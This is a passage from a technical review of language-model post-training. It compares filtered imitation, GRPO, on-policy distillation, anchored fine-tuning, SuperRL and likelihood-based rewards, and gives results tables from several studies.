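Filtered imitation learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but its entropy then fell quickly and GRPO overtook it. Training on wrong answers helped only in some cases. A basic policy gradient that gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 did worse than GRPO, mostly because of problems on which all four answers were wrong. Updating on these problems lowers the probability of everything the policy wrote without raising the probability of anything better. GRPO avoids this because its advantages are zero when all the answers are wrong.

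In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a much larger gap. The task was to filter and transform a range of integers and then compute a number such as a count or a median. Both methods trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 73 problems, which the model could sometimes solve. Chaudhry registered the main predictions before training. He tried 27 combinations of settings and prompts for filtered imitation but used a single published recipe for GRPO.

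| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Filtered imitation, one round | 66.9% |
| Filtered imitation, three rounds | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

GRPO beat one round of filtering by 10.9 points, and two more rounds of filtering closed about 30 per cent of that gap. GRPO sampled more outputs in this comparison, but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets of problems where both methods sampled the same number.

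Most of GRPO's gain on these 73 problems came from the hardest third of the test, where filtered imitation barely helped. One likely reason is that most answers in the filtered set are to easy problems. If the policy writes 100 answers to each of two problems, with pass rates of 90 and 10 per cent, the filter keeps 90 answers to the first and 10 to the second. GRPO gives each passing answer an advantage of 0.33 on the first problem and 3 on the second, so the advantages of the passing answers add up to 30 on both. In one of Chaudhry's filtered sets, about a third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers.

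Sampling frequency probably explains part of the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues drew new samples at every iteration, whereas Chaudhry's one-round version used only the starting model's answers. Khalifa and colleagues had also found that a model learns to use required words much more slowly when the samples come from a fixed model. Even three rounds are few compared with GRPO's 300 sampling steps, so the remaining 7.7-point gap could come from more frequent sampling or from learning from failures. The experiment used only one synthetic task and one model, so it can't show which.

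### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation replaces the verdict on a whole output with a score for each token. It needs a set of prompts, a student and a teacher whose token probabilities the developer can compute. In ordinary distillation, the student imitates the teacher's finished answers. Here the student writes the answer, and each of its tokens gets the advantage

log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π(token | text so far)

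where π is the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the advantage is −3.9. If the teacher would have given it 0.6, the advantage is +0.18. The student then makes a policy-gradient update, which on average reduces the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) shows the effect on a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave its lowest scores to tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. The final answer was also wrong, but it received no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

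On-policy distillation trains the student on its own mistakes, as reinforcement learning and DAgger do. It drops the sparse reward, so the student still gets a gradient when every answer in a group fails. The student also has no separate reward model to exploit, although it will copy the teacher's faults.

The savings can be large. The developers of Qwen3 compared two ways of continuing from the same kind of imitation-trained model:

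| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a teacher's answers | 55.0% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In a similar experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60 per cent on AIME after imitating answers to 400,000 prompts, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70 per cent. Extrapolating from the earlier progress, the lab estimated that imitation alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70 per cent. By that estimate, on-policy distillation needed a ninth as much compute as imitation if the teacher's answers already existed, and about a thirtieth as much if the developer had to generate them.

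These figures exclude the compute used to produce the teacher. In another experiment, the lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. The lab concluded that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy and relatively little to learn it.

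### Redundant token scores

On-policy distillation scores every token of an answer, but many of those scores are redundant. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter student write 64 answers to one mathematics problem. They then trained it on only the opening of each answer, varying the length of that opening from 128 to 7,168 tokens. Training on more than the first 1,024 tokens added little to the student's accuracy on other problems.

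Later tokens could have been less useful, so the researchers also divided the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained the student on one block at a time. Training on any block closed about 92 per cent of the gap between the student's and the teacher's log-probabilities in that block, and between 46.5 and 70.4 per cent of the gap in each of the other three. The student could therefore learn from the later tokens, but it could learn much of the same from other parts of the answer. This is another reason not to use the number of scored tokens as a measure of how much a model learns.

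Training can exploit the overlap by stopping answers early. Yao and colleagues chose a random maximum length for each batch, usually short but sometimes the full 7,168 tokens. In mathematics, each update took about 45 per cent as much compute as training on full answers, and accuracy was essentially the same (63.2 per cent, against 62.5). In programming, a setting with more long answers performed competitively with about 60 per cent of the compute. Cutting nearly every answer at 1,024 tokens lowered accuracy in mathematics to 58.2 per cent, so the later tokens do contain information the earlier ones lack.

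### Imitation with different weights

Another approach leaves sampling out and changes only the weight on each reference token. Its justification starts from the expected reward, which can be written as an average over the starting model's outputs:

expected reward = E( r(x, y) × π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ), with y sampled from ρ

Any positive number u is at least 1 + log u, so replacing the ratio π/ρ with 1 + log(π/ρ) gives a lower bound on the expected reward. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, imitating the passing texts raises this bound because it raises their average log-probability. The bound is exact when the ratio is 1 and loosens as the ratio moves away from 1. At a ratio of 10, for example, 1 + log u is only 3.3.

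Wu and colleagues proposed dynamic fine-tuning to remove the factor 1/π from the imitation gradient. The method multiplies each reference token's loss by the token's current probability. In the "Berlin" example, the upward push of 0.8 becomes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of about 0.01 instead of 0.99. The push is largest at a probability of one half, so the model learns most from tokens to which it already assigns moderate probability and almost nothing from those to which it assigns very low probability.

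Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that this weighting gives a tighter guarantee than ordinary imitation unless all the reference texts are equally probable. But texts that become more probable get more weight, which can make them more probable still, so the model concentrates on fewer and fewer of them and drifts away from where it started. They therefore added a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. They tested this method on multiple-choice medical questions, training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on 10,000 examples.

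| Training | Average accuracy | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | – |
| Imitation | 33.4% | 0.52 |
| Weighted imitation | 26.0% | 0.52 |
| Weighted imitation with an anchor | 42.0% | 0.65 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 51.2 |
| DAPO | 42.3% | 21.6 |

Anchored imitation nearly matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and took 3 per cent as long. Like reinforcement learning, it favours outputs the policy can already produce, but it avoids the instability that sampling causes because it doesn't sample. Without sampling, it also can't search for solutions that the references lack. Storing the second model more than doubled the memory needed, although a LoRA version avoided most of that increase and still scored 39.5 per cent.

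The near-tie with DAPO deserves some caution, because the two reinforcement learning recipes' scores differ by almost 10 points. The benefits also vary by task. In mathematics, weighting alone improved greatly on ordinary imitation, and with 30,000 examples it did slightly better than weighting with the anchor. On programming problems, anchored imitation beat ordinary imitation by only 0.6 points.

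### Imitation when every attempt fails

*SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) chooses between the two updates separately for each problem, so there is no schedule to tune. The policy writes several solutions, and if any of them earns a reward, the method makes a policy-gradient update. If all of them fail, the reward provides no gradient, so the method trains the policy to imitate a reference solution instead. With eight attempts, a problem with a pass rate of 1 per cent leads to imitation 92 per cent of the time, and one with a pass rate of 50 per cent leads to it 0.4 per cent of the time.

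During training with SuperRL, the policy fell back on imitation 728 times on a hard set of mathematics problems and 19 times on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues trained models on five sets of problems and tested each model on seven test sets. SuperRL beat plain reinforcement learning in 24 of the 35 combinations and lost in 10. The largest gain, 29.9 points, was on a test that may have had only seven problems, since all the imitation-only scores on it are multiples of one-seventh.

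SuperRL can also switch from imitation to reinforcement learning too early. On questions about tables, it used the policy gradient for a problem after a single lucky success. It scored only 18.5 per cent, compared with 30.0 for reinforcement learning alone and 38.6 for a full stage of imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

### The probability of the reference answer

Some datasets contain a reference answer but not the reasoning that leads to it. A model can write its own reasoning z and then receive a reward based on how probable the reference answer a* is after that reasoning. This method doesn't require a program to check answers, and the model doesn't have to generate an answer.

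*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses the probability itself as the reward. For short answers that must match exactly, this equals the average of a pass-or-fail reward, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that it is never noisier than sampling an answer and checking it. For long answers, the probability is too small to be useful. A 200-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. If better reasoning raised the typical token probability to 0.55, the total would rise to about 10⁻⁵², which is still practically zero, while its logarithm would rise clearly, from −139 to −120. *RLPR* (2025) avoids the problem by averaging the token probabilities, because multiplying them made the reward noisy and too sensitive to synonyms.

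Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards on Qwen and Llama models. With the logarithm as the reward, the average gradient has two parts:

log π(a* | x, z) × ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(a* | x, z)

The update has two parts. A policy gradient reinforces reasoning after which the model gives the answer a high probability, and ordinary imitation trains the model on the answer itself. The update therefore still searches for good reasoning, and it has a gradient even when no attempt would have produced the right answer.

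In mathematics with short answers, the logarithmic reward did at least as well as a pass-or-fail reward, and the model predicted the reference answers much better. On long answers, it was the only reward that worked consistently, but it only matched imitation. The model's reasoning also shrank to almost nothing, so it was in effect doing ordinary imitation. KL penalties and rewards for longer reasoning preserved the reasoning but made the results worse.

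Wang and colleagues, by contrast, got better open-ended answers by rewarding the model for matching the reference's meaning. The two results are compatible because Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well a model reproduces or predicts the reference, which is what imitation trains it to do, while Wang and colleagues used a judge that could prefer answers worded differently from the reference.

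### Which stage comes first

Most developers still run imitation before reinforcement learning, so that reinforcement learning has some successes to reinforce. Verma likewise advises starting with imitation and adding partial credit if the reward then stays at zero.

Reinforcement learning can fail when the model has not first been trained by imitation. In Mukobi and colleagues' experiments, PPO did not significantly raise the reward when it started from the raw LLaMA model, but it produced a large gain after the model had been trained to imitate about 12,000 instruction examples. SuperHF improved even the raw model, but after imitation a wider range of KL penalties gave both high rewards and varied answers. Chu and colleagues' PPO runs also failed without imitation first, although DeepSeek-R1-Zero succeeded in mathematics without it.

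An imitation stage can also do harm. On the medical questions, DAPO scored 42.3 per cent by itself, 40.2 after ordinary imitation and 44.1 after anchored imitation, so the harm came from how ordinary imitation changed the model. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' 35 combinations of training and test problems, imitation followed by reinforcement learning did worse than reinforcement learning alone in 24 and better in 11. It did succeed on the table questions, which came with plentiful solutions from DeepSeek-R1 that probably taught the model methods it would not have found by itself.

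Running the first stage for too long makes such damage more likely, as happened in the card-game experiments. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) warn that long imitation training on little data causes overfitting. They propose moving to PPO, with a reward equal to the log-probability of an output under the imitation-trained model minus its log-probability under the pretrained one. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this raised the average score over four kinds of test from 30.0 to 32.4 without new human annotations. But the second stage can also reduce accuracy. With Llama, accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 25.7 to 18.3 per cent when the model reasoned before answering.

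Imitation can also come after reinforcement learning, when a developer has to teach the model new facts. Thinking Machines Lab did this with Qwen3-8B and its own company documents. The table shows accuracy on questions about the documents and on the explicit requests in IFEval.

| Training | Company questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Imitation of documents only | 43% | 45% |
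| Imitation of 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat examples came from Qwen3-8B itself, but no proportion of them fully preserved its ability to follow instructions. In a separate test, training a larger Qwen model to imitate only its own answers also lowered its IFEval score at every practical learning rate. The lab argues that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so each update changes the model a little and its old answers gradually become off-policy. In the final row of the table, using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher restored most of the lost ability without erasing the new facts. The developers needed neither a stronger model nor another round of reinforcement learning.
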